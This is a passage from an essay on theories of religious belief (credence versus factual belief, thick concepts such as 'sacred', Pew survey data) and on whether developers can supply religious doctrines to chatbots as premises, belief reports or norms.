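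Van Leeuwen compares credence to the imagining in children's games. A column from the public broadcaster WGBH (2014) describes children who pretend that a piece of Play-Doh is a cookie but know that they shouldn't really bite it. They still act on their factual belief about Play-Doh during the game, but the pretense doesn't affect what they eat at dinner. Unlike a game, though, credence is reverent and helps make someone a member of a group. If the evidence compelled everyone to accept a doctrine, accepting it couldn't distinguish members from outsiders.

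The theory doesn't imply that believers are lying. Van Leeuwen describes ordinary religious people as neither fakers nor fanatics. *The depth and limits of imaginative immersion in religious cognition* points out that the theory also leaves open whether their doctrines are true, because it concerns only the attitude people take to them.

### Evidence from what believers do

Believers often don't act as though they hold their doctrines as plain facts. Van Leeuwen's *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation* cites a field experiment in which Muslim shopkeepers in Morocco chose how much to give to charity. All of those who answered while the call to prayer was audible chose the most generous option, but fewer than half of those who answered in the 20 minutes after it did. A shopkeeper who believes as a plain fact that God is watching and punishes selfishness has the same reason to be generous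 all day.

He finds the same pattern elsewhere. Vezo people in Madagascar were less likely to say that a dead ancestor could see or think when researchers asked them outside a ritual setting. Studies in Spain, Texas and Vanuatu had similar results. People in strongly Christian American states look at less pornography than other Americans on Sundays, but more during the rest of the week. A geologist may profess in church that the Earth is young but never use the idea in his research, although it might lead to a breakthrough if it were true.

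Some of this evidence has other explanations. The pornography figures compare states, so they don't show that the same people behave differently on Sunday and Monday, or that those people are Christians. The shopkeepers may have an ordinary factual belief and need reminding of it. Drivers who know that the police use speed cameras still slow down when they see a warning sign, so responding to a reminder doesn't show that people only imagine what they say they believe.

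The Vezo result is harder to explain as forgetting, because the question reminded people of their ancestors. It also matters most to a developer, since it concerns the dead. An interviewer might record different beliefs about ancestors depending on whether the interview took place during a ritual or in a clinic.

### Costly action and partial confidence

The philosopher Maarten Boudry and the biologist Jerry Coyne reject the theory. Coyne (2016), in *Maarten Boudry on the nature of religious beliefs*, explains their view that religious people often accept doctrine as fact, including the creation story in Genesis and the inerrancy of the Qur'an. They also point out that people do a great deal for religious reasons, some of it with terrible consequences. Parents who withhold medicine from a sick child because they trust in prayer don't seem to be acting on a separate set of beliefs that they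 set aside after church.

Terrorists who die for their religion are an extreme case. Van Leeuwen would call their attitude "extremist credence" because contrary evidence did not change it. This reply also weakens his theory, because if an attitude can govern how a person lives and dies and still be a credence, we can't identify credence by its limited effect on action. We have to rely on its resistance to evidence, and people also resist evidence on many subjects unrelated to religion. The two sides also disagree about what the dispute is. Coyne (2015), in *I'm a philosopher! I haz a paper with Maarten Boudry on religious belief*, says that he and Boudry aren't claiming a contrast between fakers and fanatics.

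A great sacrifice doesn't by itself prove factual belief. Soldiers die for their countries out of loyalty, without any unusual belief about the facts, and Van Leeuwen thinks credence expresses loyalty. Better evidence would be a sacrifice that makes sense only if the doctrine is true and that wins no approval from the group. The parents' refusal of medicine would be stronger evidence if nobody in their congregation could find out about it.

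Ordinary belief also comes in degrees. Van Leeuwen's book describes a member of the Vineyard, an evangelical movement, who got a shock from a coffeemaker. In religious settings this person called the shock a demonic attack, but they also repaired the machine. Many people who pray for healing also see a doctor. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that someone about 75 percent confident that a demon caused the shock, or that prayer would work, could still sensibly repair the machine or see a doctor.

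Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a woman's illness will cost her 100 units of suffering if she relies on prayer and it fails, and nothing if it works. A doctor would certainly cure her, but the treatment costs 5 units. If p is her confidence in prayer, relying on it alone has an expected cost of:

(1 − p) × 100

At p = 0.75, relying on prayer alone has an expected loss of 25, so she should see the doctor. She should skip the doctor only if p is above 0.95. A developer who told a system only that prayer heals would give it a stronger belief than hers, and the system might advise her to skip the appointment. So even if her belief is factual, the developer needs to know how confident she is.

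The reviewer also asks why people feel the need to reconcile religion with science. Nobody feels torn between believing that the Earth is old and imagining that it is young. Yet people who accept the geology usually read Genesis as myth or metaphor, and people who insist on Genesis usually say that the geologists are wrong. If they took different attitudes towards the two ideas, they could keep both without tension. The reviewer presents this as a testable conjecture and notes that Van Leeuwen has no systematic evidence of how many believers are of each kind.

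### The physicist and the playground

The philosopher Neil Levy agrees that believers often fail to act on their doctrines, but he doesn't think a special attitude explains it. In *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* (2017), he argues that people's use of other beliefs also depends on context, and that whether a belief is religious doesn't predict whether it will behave this way. He explains the pattern by fluency, or how easily people can think with an idea. He points out that people with a college education in evolution often accept the theory but draw conclusions that conflict with it, because they find it hard to picture. Some religious ideas are easy to think with in almost any context, and even scientists show signs of having to suppress creationist ideas about the origin of species.

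Van Leeuwen compares the religious believer to a child on a playground, playing a game in which red blocks are cookies. During the game, the child hands you a block when you ask for a cookie. After the game she hands you a real cookie, though the pretense is no harder to understand than before. Van Leeuwen thinks Levy's account instead makes the believer like a physicist who knows that a falling object covers a distance of d = ½gt² (where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time) but doesn't use the formula to judge when a ball will land. He thinks this comparison is wrong because "God is watching" is an easy idea on any day of the week.

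This is a good reply about the shopkeepers, since the idea of a watching God is unlikely to become hard to think about within minutes. Van Leeuwen's other reply is less persuasive. He says that "factual belief" is a technical term for states that guide action in all settings and respond to evidence, so Levy's counterexamples don't count as factual beliefs. But under this definition, no ordinary belief that depends on its setting could refute the distinction. He still needs to show that the features in his definition go together in real people.

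Talmont-Kaminski (2016), in a commentary on *Religious credence is not factual belief*, says that Van Leeuwen hasn't shown that religious credence and factual belief are distinct attitudes. To show this, researchers would need to measure a representative sample of attitudes in several cultures and see whether they form separate clusters. Rain dances are a possible counterexample to the distinction. The dancers expect rain, so a dry week is evidence against their belief, and they must reason from that belief to plan the ritual. Talmont-Kaminski suggests that the main difference is in how people check a claim. When someone tells us the way to a gas station, we consider both whether the directions are plausible and whether the person is likely to know, but religious institutions encourage people to judge a claim by who makes it. He adds that the threat of divine punishment can improve behavior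 only if people take it as a real possibility, so credence can't be very different from factual belief.

Levy's later work also emphasizes trust in a source. According to Van Leeuwen, in *Group identity and the willful subversion of rationality* (2024), Levy thinks a woman who believes her pastor about the talking snake in Eden reasons the same way as a student who believes her professor about E = mc². Van Leeuwen answers that this leaves out a deliberate kind of irrationality. He borrows a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man threatened by a robber drinks a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying. Van Leeuwen thinks groups value irrationality for a similar reason. A member who stays only while the evidence favors staying may leave when it changes, so a belief that ignores evidence is a better sign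 of loyalty.

Levy and Van Leeuwen each allow that the other's account may fit some cases. Levy (2024), in *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes*, claims that content explains the odd behavior in many cases but far from all. In replies to three commentaries in *Zygon*, Van Leeuwen denies saying that all religious belief is credence. He thinks that many people, probably most, have religious credences alongside their factual beliefs, but that researchers have to find out which attitude prevails in each community.

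### Hinges, pictures and ways of life

One of those commentaries, Cavallarin and Van Eyghen's *Religious credences as hinges* (2025), compares credences to "hinges", Ludwig Wittgenstein's term in *On Certainty* for commitments so basic that we rely on them whenever we weigh evidence. One example is that the world existed before you were born, and we don't usually call people irrational for failing to prove it. *Religious credences as hinges* argues that the resemblance should change our view of whether credences are rational.

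Van Leeuwen proposes that a commitment is a hinge for someone only if she has no plausible system of ideas from which she could doubt it. You may be certain that your front door is locked, but you know what it would mean to be wrong, so that belief isn't a hinge. He allows that "God exists" may be a hinge for some people, though many believers say they struggle with doubt. "Jonah lived in a whale for three days" is a hinge for almost no one.

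A hinge would be difficult to supply as context because it affects what a person counts as evidence. A woman for whom God's existence is a hinge may see her recovery from an illness as an answer to prayer. Adding the sentence "God exists" to an AI system's instructions doesn't give the system her way of judging recoveries.

Wittgenstein had discussed religious belief more directly in lectures around 1938, which his students wrote down. If a man says there is a German airplane overhead and Wittgenstein replies that he isn't so sure, they disagree about how probable it is, and their views are fairly close. If the man says there will be a Last Judgment and Wittgenstein gives the same reply, the gulf between them is enormous. The believer has a picture that guides everything he does, and Wittgenstein doesn't think in those terms at all. Like Van Leeuwen, Wittgenstein separates religious belief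 from evidence. But his believer keeps the Judgment in mind all week, so the evidence about Sundays doesn't apply to him.

In 1955 the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite went further and argued that a religious assertion declares an intention to live in a certain way. A Christian who says that God is love commits herself to a loving way of life and connects it with the Christian stories, which can support her resolve even if she doesn't think they are true. Braithwaite observed that *The Pilgrim's Progress*, which everyone knows is fiction, had greatly influenced English Christians. If he is right, premise 2 is false, and the Christian's statement belongs to V in the notation A = f(V, C).

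The obvious objection is that most believers mean what they say. A mother who prays for her son's recovery is asking for something to happen, and she doesn't think she is announcing a policy. Cognition and Culture's *Religious beliefs* notes that believers often regard their beliefs as objectively true, and that attempts to practice religion as a fiction, such as the Anglican Sea of Faith movement, have had only limited success. The objection is strong against Braithwaite, because he was describing what people mean by their assertions. It is weaker against Van Leeuwen, who allows that people may not know which attitude they are taking.

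### Can both sides be right?

Another way to study attitudes is to ask how people judge disagreements. Heiphetz, Spelke and colleagues (2013), in *The development of reasoning about beliefs*, showed 107 children and 59 adults in the United States pairs of characters who disagreed, and asked whether only one of them could be right or both could. The characters disagreed about facts, such as whether germs are very small or very big, preferences, such as which color is prettiest, or religion, such as whether some people go to heaven after they die. The table gives the percentage of responses in which participants said only one character could be right.

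| Subject of the disagreement | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–10 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 92 | 88 | 80 |
| Religion | 72 | 47 | 34 |
| Preference | 44 | 10 | 10 |

Every age group placed religion between preference and fact. Adults placed it about 34 percent [(34 − 10) / (80 − 10)] of the way from preference to fact, and the youngest children placed it about 58 percent of the way. So the adults treated religious disagreements more like disagreements about color than like disagreements about germs.

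The factual questions were very easy, such as whether the first American president was George Washington or Harry Potter. Participants might have said that only one person could be right because they already knew the answer. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with an invented planet called Tamsena, where people disagreed about how many mountains there were, or about whether invisible spirits lived underground or in the treetops. Across all ages, participants said that only one person could be right in 75 percent of their answers about facts, 52 percent about religion and 20 percent about preferences. Religion was still in the middle, but closer to fact than it had been for adults in the first experiment.

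People differed far more than the averages show. Heiphetz and colleagues write that few participants gave the same answer to every question in a category, and they conclude that people really do see religion as something in between. But in their data, 59 percent of adults gave the same answer to all four questions about faith, which set a believer against an unbeliever over matters such as whether God can do miracles. Twenty percent always said that only one person could be right, and 39 percent always said that both could. If every adult had chosen "only one" with the average probability of 41 percent on each question, only about 15 percent would have been consistent by chance. Many adults therefore seem to have had a settled view, but they disagreed about whether both people could be right.

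The paper also appears to make an error about doctrine, meaning disagreements between two believers, such as whether there is one god or many. According to the text, adults were more willing to accept that both sides could be right about faith than about doctrine. The figures show the reverse, with adults answering that only one person could be right 41 percent of the time on faith and 26 percent on doctrine. The paper's other tests are consistent with the figures.

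It isn't clear what people meant when they said both could be right. Some may have thought religion resembles a preference, while others may have thought nobody can prove either side wrong, or been reluctant to tell a stranger that someone's religion is false. The samples were also small, mostly white and largely Christian, and Heiphetz and colleagues expect that people in conservative or religiously uniform societies might treat religion more like fact. Those are the societies for which a developer would most want to supply religion as context.

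### "Think" and "believe" in five countries

*To Believe Is Not to Think* (Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann, 2021) studied more varied societies by looking at the words people use. English speakers tend to say that someone "thinks" it is raining but "believes" that Jesus rose from the dead. The researchers asked whether people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu make a similar distinction, using local counterparts of the two verbs. Some anthropologists would not expect the distinction outside the West, because they regard "belief" as a Western idea and think people elsewhere simply know their gods exist.

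In the first study, 344 people completed 25 sentences by choosing one of the two verbs. Ten sentences had religious content and 15 were about ordinary facts, such as Brazil being in South America. In the second, another 388 people completed the same sentences in their own words. The third, with 328 participants, changed the story but kept the final sentence the same. In one story, Kerry studied at a medical school that teaches that water cures headaches and aspirin doesn't. In the other, Terry belongs to a church that teaches that prayer cures illness and medicine doesn't. Both refuse aspirin, and participants had to say whether each woman "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure.

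The table shows how strongly a religious sentence or story was associated with "believe" or its counterpart. Zero would mean no difference, and the numbers aren't percentages.

| Country | Choice of two verbs | Own words | Matched stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | .24 | .20 | .15 |
| Thailand | .27 | .14 | .15 |
| China | .19 | .17 | .11 |
| Vanuatu | .20 | .09 | .08 |
| Ghana | .09 | .06 | .02 |

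All the differences were statistically significant except the one for matched stories in Ghana. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that the Ghanaian result may be an accident of the experiment, or that many people there hold religious ideas in a more matter-of-fact way. The main Ghanaian sample was rural, and a small follow-up with Ghanaian undergraduates did seem to find the difference, so a cultural explanation may apply to only some Ghanaians.

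The matched stories are the best evidence that the choice of verb depends on more than what a belief is about. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also doubt that "believe" merely signals low confidence, because people used it no more often for obscure facts, such as bronze containing more copper than tin, than for famous ones. This comparison doesn't fully rule out that explanation, though, since a character may be completely sure of an obscure fact.

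Participants also may not have been identifying credence as Van Leeuwen defines it. Terry refuses aspirin every time her friends offer it, so the church's teaching guides what she does in everyday life. On his theory, a factual belief should guide action this way, yet participants were more likely to use "believe" for her than for Kerry. They may have been marking where she got the idea, or how much it means to her. The experiments show that people in several cultures distinguish religious belief from ordinary belief, but their distinction may not be the one Van Leeuwen draws.

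### From an attitude to an input

The World Values Survey asks people whether they *believe* in life after death. If people in many languages prefer that word for religious attitudes, a "yes" could record either a factual belief or a credence. A developer can't tell which from the survey, and the difference affects the advice.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to cremate his father, and he says that the soul suffers when the body burns. If Levy's account fits him, he expects cremation to make his father suffer, and his belief could count as a factual input, like the water level in the desert city. If he lost trust in the priest who taught him the doctrine, he would have a reason to reconsider.

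If Van Leeuwen's account fits the son, the developer would misdescribe him by recording his father's suffering as a fact. The son may not expect his father to feel anything. He wants to bury him as his family has always buried its dead, and a calculation of how much suffering he could prevent for the price of a coffin might offend him. His commitment functions as a value, although he has expressed it as a claim about the soul.

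No national setting would suit both kinds of believer. Suppose 800 of a town's 1,000 people say that the soul suffers, and 400 of them hold this as a factual belief and 400 as a credence. A system that treats it as everyone's factual belief misdescribes the 400 who hold it as a credence and the 200 who don't accept it, or 600 people in all. A system that treats it as everyone's credence also misdescribes 600.

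If Van Leeuwen is right, a setting for each person might not be enough either. A woman might say at a memorial service that her dead grandmother is watching over the family, then decide the next morning whether to sell the grandmother's house without considering this. A chatbot that stored "she believes her grandmother is watching" could give suitable advice about the service but strange advice about the sale.

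The chatbot could ask the man at the funeral home whether he would still choose burial if he were sure that his father would feel nothing. A yes wouldn't show whether he holds the doctrine as a credence or believes it as a fact, because even if he believes it as a fact, he may have another reason for burying his father.

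## Religious claims that are factual and evaluative at once

The man at the funeral home said that the soul suffers when the body burns. Whatever his attitude to this idea, it describes something that would happen to his father. If he had said instead that cremation defiles a sacred body, a developer would find the claim harder to classify, because it seems to describe the body and also condemns burning it. Premise 2, that religious commitments are beliefs about how the world is, fits the claim about suffering, but much religious language is closer to the claim about defilement.

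### Thick concepts

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls an act selfish says the agent put herself ahead of other people, and normally also criticizes her for it. "Wrong" is a thin concept, because it condemns an act without indicating what the act was like. Bernard Williams introduced these labels in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, he thought the use of a thick concept is both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". For example, whether a man is a coward depends on what he did in danger, and if he is one, other people have a reason not to rely on him.

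"Sin" fits this account well. Calling a lie a sin both classifies it as an offense against God and condemns it. "Ritually impure" is a more descriptive and less condemning term. In the biblical Book of Numbers, anyone who touches a dead body is unclean for seven days, so a daughter who prepares her father for burial becomes impure by doing her duty. Calling her impure implies a rule about what she should do next, such as keeping away from the sanctuary, but doesn't criticize her.

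"Karma" looks more factual than either, since it refers to a kind of cause and effect. *The workings of karma, naturalized and otherwise* (2020), a post on a blog about Indian philosophy, describes the core of karma in Buddhist texts as the idea that good actions and a good character typically improve the agent's own well-being. The word "good" is part of the causal claim. Suppose a developer gives a system this idea, and a fisherman asks whether his trade will harm him in his next life. If the system's principles allow fishing, it will tell him not to worry. A Buddhist who thinks it wrong to kill fish would tell him the opposite. In the notation A = f(V, C), this circumstance depends on the values, so C becomes C(V). The system doesn't have the Buddhist's belief until it also has the Buddhist's view of which actions are good.

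If the developer replaces "good" with a description, the claim may still be evaluative. Buddhist texts trace bad actions to craving, aversion and delusion, so the developer could rewrite the claim as "actions free from craving, aversion and delusion benefit the agent". But Buddhists call these states defilements, and calling something a defilement already implies that people should get rid of it. The philosopher Matthew MacKenzie, in a passage reproduced in *Karma Involves Descriptive and Normative Claims (MacKenzie)* (2013), writes that the Buddhist tradition has no dichotomy between fact and value. Outsiders can still use the distinction, just as a linguist can identify the verbs in a language whose speakers have no word for "verb", but a developer can't expect to find factual and evaluative claims already separated in Buddhist texts.

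### Rewriting "this river is sacred"

Suppose a town council asks a chatbot where to put a wastewater pipe, and the cheapest site is on a river that residents call sacred. The chatbot's developer wants to split "this river is sacred" into a neutral fact and a value, so that the chatbot can use the fact and keep its own values.

One possible fact is that most residents revere the river, a belief report that a survey could check. The system can infer from it that the pipe would upset people, which may be reason enough to recommend another site. But the residents were talking about the river, not themselves. If the council laid the pipe secretly, nobody would be upset, yet a resident who found out later would say the council had done wrong from the start. If young people stopped revering the river, their grandparents would probably say they had forgotten it was sacred.

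"A goddess lives in this river and pollution angers her" is at least about the river, and a system with a principle against provoking powerful beings would again reject the pipe. But the new sentence replaces reverence with caution. A dangerous current is also a reason to be careful around a river, and it doesn't make the river sacred. The new sentence may also misstate the theology, because some residents might think that sewage can't trouble a goddess but that dumping it in her river is still disrespectful.

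The developer could instead drop the claim about the goddess and keep the reverence, as in "this river deserves reverence". Some unbelievers would be comfortable with that. New Humanist's *shock and awe* describes a disagreement among humanists over the word "sacred", which some want to abandon and others want to use for a distinctive kind of emotional experience. But an atheist who reveres the river for its beauty has no reason to prefer it to a more beautiful one nearby. The sentence also openly expresses a value, so adding it changes V.

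A fourth version combines the two parts: "this is the river where priests hold the spring rite, and people ought to revere it." It identifies the right river and states the attitude openly, but it doesn't settle new cases. If a canal carries some of the water to a farm and a pilgrim takes a bottle of it home, the residents might agree at once on whether the canal is sacred and whether the pilgrim may pour what is left down the sink. The developer's description doesn't answer either question.

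### Whether the two parts come apart

The philosopher John McDowell used this difficulty with new cases to argue that we can't separate the two parts of such a concept. Applied to the river, his argument has three steps:

1. If "sacred" were a neutral description plus an attitude, someone could learn from the description alone which things residents call sacred, without understanding why they revere them.
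2. Nobody could do that reliably in new cases, such as the canal and the bottle.
3. So "sacred" isn't a neutral description plus an attitude.

The outsider doesn't have to share the residents' reverence. In a passage quoted in *From thick to thin* (Elstein and Hurka, 2009), McDowell accepts that an outsider can predict how a community will use a word without sharing its admiration, but he thinks the outsider must at least try to make sense of that admiration.

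Elstein and Hurka give the best reply on behalf of separabilists, who hold that we can split any thick claim into a description and an evaluation. They accept step 2 for the important moral concepts and reject step 1. They concede that McDowell's argument works against analyses in which the description settles every case, a pattern that fits an ethnic slur, which picks out a nationality and adds contempt. But a description can also specify only the general type of feature that matters and leave the rest to evaluation. One person thinks a just distribution is an equal one, and another thinks it rewards merit. They can be using the same concept if "just" means that a distribution is good because of some feature of how it divides things up. Their disagreement is then about which feature makes it good. The pattern is roughly:

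x is good, and x has some features of type A that make anything with those features good.

For the river, this might become "the river deserves reverence, and it has some connection with the divine that makes anything with that connection deserve reverence". This keeps more of the original meaning than any of the developer's four versions. It is about the river, and it distinguishes sacredness from danger and beauty. It also allows for two residents disagreeing about the canal, because one may think the connection belongs to the water and the other to the place.

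It still can't be used as a neutral fact, because the system has to judge what deserves reverence to know which connections count. Elstein and Hurka intended their analysis to leave room for that judgment. If McDowell is right, the developer has no separate description to supply. Even if the separabilists are right and there is one, the system won't reach the residents' conclusions about new cases unless the developer also supplies the evaluation. But the separabilist analysis does show where the value enters, so the developer can admit to having added it.

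A language model that predicted the residents' answers about the canal wouldn't settle the dispute. It would have learned the word from texts by people who revere rivers as well as describe them, so its success wouldn't show that a neutral description is enough.

The value might follow from the facts alone. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued that something like this happens with "rude". Foot thought that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offense by showing a lack of respect must accept that it is rude, and that to call it rude is to condemn it. If "blasphemous" worked the same way, a developer could supply the fact that a cartoon mocks God and the condemnation would follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the usual reply, which is that people reject words that carry values they don't share. Someone can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display and refuse to condemn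 it as lewd. Pérez de la Fuente recounts in *Blasphemy as a Thick Concept* that Oscar Wilde answered an accusation of blasphemy at his trial by saying that it was not one of his words.

This reply may not refute Foot, since a dried plum is a prune even if a shopper refuses to call it one. But it still creates a problem for the developer, because a system could accept every neutral fact about the river and, like Wilde, decline to use the word that is supposed to follow from them.

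The developer might ask believers to separate the factual and evaluative parts of their claims, but the question could change what they think. Williams suggested that reflecting on whether to keep using a traditional concept tends to disturb or replace it. A resident may never have considered whether she means that a goddess lives in the river or that her family has always bathed there. If a chatbot asks her to choose, she may give an answer she didn't have before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether such reflection would destroy the concept, since she might keep it and find a new use for it.

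### Three kinds of claim in the Sabbath

Even when single words cause no difficulty, a religious commitment can contain several kinds of claim. The table separates three of them.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it is about | Place in A = f(V, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical or cosmological | "The dead are reborn" | What happened, or what exists | C |
| Evaluative | "God is good" | What deserves praise, trust or reverence | Mostly V |
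| Practical | "Keep the fast" | What to do | A, or a rule that leads straight to it |

Premise 2 is plausible for historical and cosmological claims. "God is good" is phrased as a description and implies that God exists, but a person who says it also praises God, and what she means depends on what she counts as good. "Keep the fast" is an instruction, so it can't be true or false. A believer who derives this instruction from a claim about God also needs the principle that people ought to do what God commands.

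Sabbath observance combines a factual claim, an evaluation and a command. The Book of Exodus says that God made the world in six days and rested on the seventh, which is a cosmological claim. It also says that God blessed the seventh day and made it holy, which is an evaluation, and it tells people not to work that day. A Jewish woman who lights candles on Friday evening may never have thought of these as separate commitments.

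If we separate them, the cosmological claim is easy to replace. Deuteronomy also tells the Israelites to keep the Sabbath, but the reason it gives is that God brought them out of slavery in Egypt. Many observant Jews accept that the universe is billions of years old and still keep the Sabbath strictly. So if a developer gives a system the belief that God made the world in six days, the user may reject that belief and not need it for her practice.

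The instruction not to work on the Sabbath is harder to apply by itself. Rabbinic law lists 39 categories of forbidden work, so a man may study until he is exhausted but may not light a match. Neither an employer's definition of work nor a physicist's would lead to that result. When electric lights arrived, rabbis had to decide whether the old categories covered a switch, and even those who forbade it gave different reasons. The law also puts saving a life above keeping the Sabbath, so a rabbi would tell a woman who goes into labor on a Saturday to drive to the hospital. If she asked a chatbot that had only the rule against work, it might tell her to wait.

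Pérez de la Fuente reports the philosopher A. W. Moore's distinction between "disengaged" and "engaged" understanding of a concept. People who aren't Jewish can understand the Sabbath in a disengaged way, by recognizing when the concept applies. To understand it in an engaged way, a person has to accept the obligation and live by it. A chatbot needs only disengaged understanding to remind an observant user to send an email before sunset on Friday. That may not be enough if she asks whether to take a job that would break no Sabbath rule but leave her worrying about work all Saturday, because an adviser would have to consider what makes the day worth keeping.

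### Belief in God as a condition of being moral

Some people go further and regard belief itself as a moral requirement. *In the U.S. and other countries, fewer people now say it's necessary* (Evans, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked adults in 25 countries whether people must believe in God "to be moral and have good values". Pew surveyed 28,333 people outside the United States and 3,605 Americans from January to April 2025, by telephone, face-to-face or online depending on the country. The table compares some of the answers with earlier Pew figures on belief in God.

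| Country | Believe in God (%) | Say belief is necessary to be moral (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 100 | 99 |
| Kenya | 100 | 94 |
| India | 97 | 85 |
| Brazil | 98 | 74 |
| Argentina | 90 | 44 |
| South Korea | 47 | 47 |
| United States | 78 | 31 |
| Poland | 83 | 16 |
| Sweden | 33 | 10 |

Suppose an Indonesian respondent says yes because she thinks that people owe God their faith. For her, believing in God is part of being good, not just a factual belief that she combines with moral values an atheist could share. A homeowner who waters his lawn without knowing that the wells are low may do harm, but nobody thinks his ignorance gives him bad values. She does think an unbeliever lacks good values, and she might think the same of a chatbot that treated God's existence as background information about its users.

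People answer the question without giving their reasons, and some who say yes may have other reasons. A man might think that people behave well only if they fear punishment, which is a factual claim about human motives. He might also think that nobody can know right from wrong without God's guidance. For him, belief supports morality without being part of it. But its role differs from the water level's, because he thinks people need belief for moral life in general rather than to decide about a particular act.

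The results support the argument for supplying context more strongly where most people say no. If every Pole who called belief necessary was a believer, then about 67 percent of Poles (83 − 16) believe in God and think that unbelievers can be moral too. That figure is approximate because Pew asked about belief face-to-face and about morality by telephone a year later. An older Religion News Service report, *Most adults in US, 16 other nations say belief in God, morality*, describes similar results from Pew in 2022. In most of the countries surveyed, at least half of religiously affiliated people said that belief wasn't necessary. These believers may share many values with unbelievers, although the question doesn't establish which ones.

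A national average also hides large differences. In Hungary, two-thirds of people who call religion very important in their lives say that belief is necessary, compared with 19 percent of everyone else. The averages can change quickly. In Germany, the share who say that belief is necessary fell from 37 to 21 percent between 2022 and 2025, while in India it rose from 70 percent in 2013 to 85 percent in 2025.

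### Religion without a list of beliefs

Pew's researchers assume that people everywhere have beliefs and can report them. The anthropologist Rodney Needham challenged this assumption in *Belief, Language, and Experience* (1972), arguing that the English word "belief" doesn't name a state of mind that all peoples recognize, so researchers shouldn't attribute beliefs to people whose languages have no such concept. In *Christians as Believers* (1982), Malcolm Ruel traced the word's history within Christianity, from trust in a person to acceptance of a creed, and warned against assuming that belief is as central to other religions. Talal Asad, in *Genealogies of Religion* (1993), criticized scholars who define religion mainly by states of mind. He regarded that definition as a product of modern Christianity and pointed to medieval monasteries, where discipline and practice formed a person's faith.

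The five-country study of "think" and "believe" partly answers Needham, because people in Thailand, China and Vanuatu used a separate verb for religious ideas. It doesn't answer Ruel, since a community can have a word for belief and still care much more about ritual. The woman in Kyoto who puts rice on the family altar may know exactly how to arrange it and have no settled view about whether her ancestors are aware of it. A developer who needs a sentence about what she believes would have to invent one. Burley (2018), in *Thickening description*, endorses the complaint that philosophers have made a similar mistake by concentrating on whether belief in God is justified and neglecting the variety of religious life.

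The anthropologist Webb Keane makes a related criticism of AI companies. *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026), an Associated Press report from October, describes how companies have consulted religious leaders about the morality of their models. Keane objects to the idea that religion in general offers moral principles that a company can extract. He thinks the picture of religion as a rule book comes from the scriptural religions (in practice, Judaism, Christianity and Islam), and that using it to train AI could distort faiths whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics.

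This criticism applies most directly to supplied norms, such as "do no work on Saturday". A developer who supplies beliefs instead avoids writing a rule book, but Needham, Ruel and Asad would object to a list of doctrines in much the same way. It is also uncertain how many companies hold the view Keane attacks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral views, which seems to treat them as separable items. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says it has met people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups to learn how good character forms, and that it isn't aligning its models with any one tradition. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame who attended one of its meetings, told Fauria she was impressed by how rigorously the company engaged with religion.

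Doctrine still matters. Fauria lists it with ritual and relationships among the things companies might overlook. Muslims profess that there is no god but God and that Muhammad is his messenger, and many Christians recite a creed every Sunday. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions because of how they interpret the Bible's commands about blood, so a hospital that knew only about their meetings and friendships would be badly unprepared to treat them. The apostle Paul told the Christians of Corinth that their faith was useless if Christ had not risen from the dead. A woman who agrees with Paul and asks whether she will see her dead son again is asking a factual question.

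## Three ways to give a system a religious belief

Some religious claims, such as Paul's claim about the resurrection, are about the world. A developer who wants a system to use such a claim still has to decide how to write it into the system's instructions. Premise 4 of the argument for supplying religion as context is that a developer can give a system religious beliefs without making it endorse them. Whether this is true depends on the wording, because the developer can write the same doctrine as a claim to reason from, as information about believers, or as a rule.

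### One funeral, three instructions

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to cremate or bury his father. Cremation would be cheaper. The system's principles are to spare people needless expense, to avoid causing suffering and to consider the feelings of the bereaved. The developer is adapting it to a country where most people believe that burning a body hurts the dead person's soul, and could add any one of these sentences:

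1. "The soul survives death and suffers if the body burns." This is a supplied premise.
2. "This family believes that the soul survives death and suffers if the body burns." This is a belief report.
3. "Recommend burial." This is a supplied norm.

The system will probably recommend burial whichever sentence it is given, but for different reasons. If it has the premise, it wants to spare the father pain. If it has the report, it wants to spare the son the thought that his father is in pain. If it has the norm, it is following an instruction. A developer who tested the chatbot only on families like this one would see the same advice each time and might conclude that the wording doesn't matter.

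Suppose an old man with no living relatives dies in a hospital. His papers show that he shared the local belief about burning. A public official who doesn't share it has to arrange the funeral, and nobody else will ever know what happened to the body. She asks the chatbot what to do.

A system given the belief as a premise still favors burial, since the man's soul would suffer whether or not anyone knew. A system given it as a report favors burial only if the dead man's own wishes count, because nobody is left to upset. A system given it as a norm also favors burial, but it cannot give the official a reason if she asks.

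We can write the comparison as a formula. Burial is the better choice when

p × S + D + W > K

Here K is the extra cost of burial, p is the system's probability that the doctrine is true, and S is how much the soul would suffer from burning if it is. D is the distress that cremation would cause the living, and W is the weight the system gives to the dead man's wishes. If the doctrine is supplied as a premise, p is set to 1. A belief report leaves p at the system's own estimate but provides evidence about D and W. If the system is given a norm, it follows the norm without making the comparison.

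Suppose K is 10, S is 100 and the system's own estimate of p is 0.01. A grieving family has a D of 30. The table leaves out W and shows the total in favor of burial.

| Input | Grieving family | No relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied premise | 100 + 30 = 130 | 100 |
| Belief report | 1 + 30 = 31 | 1 |

If there are no relatives, the total under the belief report falls below the cost of 10, so the system recommends cremation unless W is more than 9. Under the premise, the total stays far above the cost.

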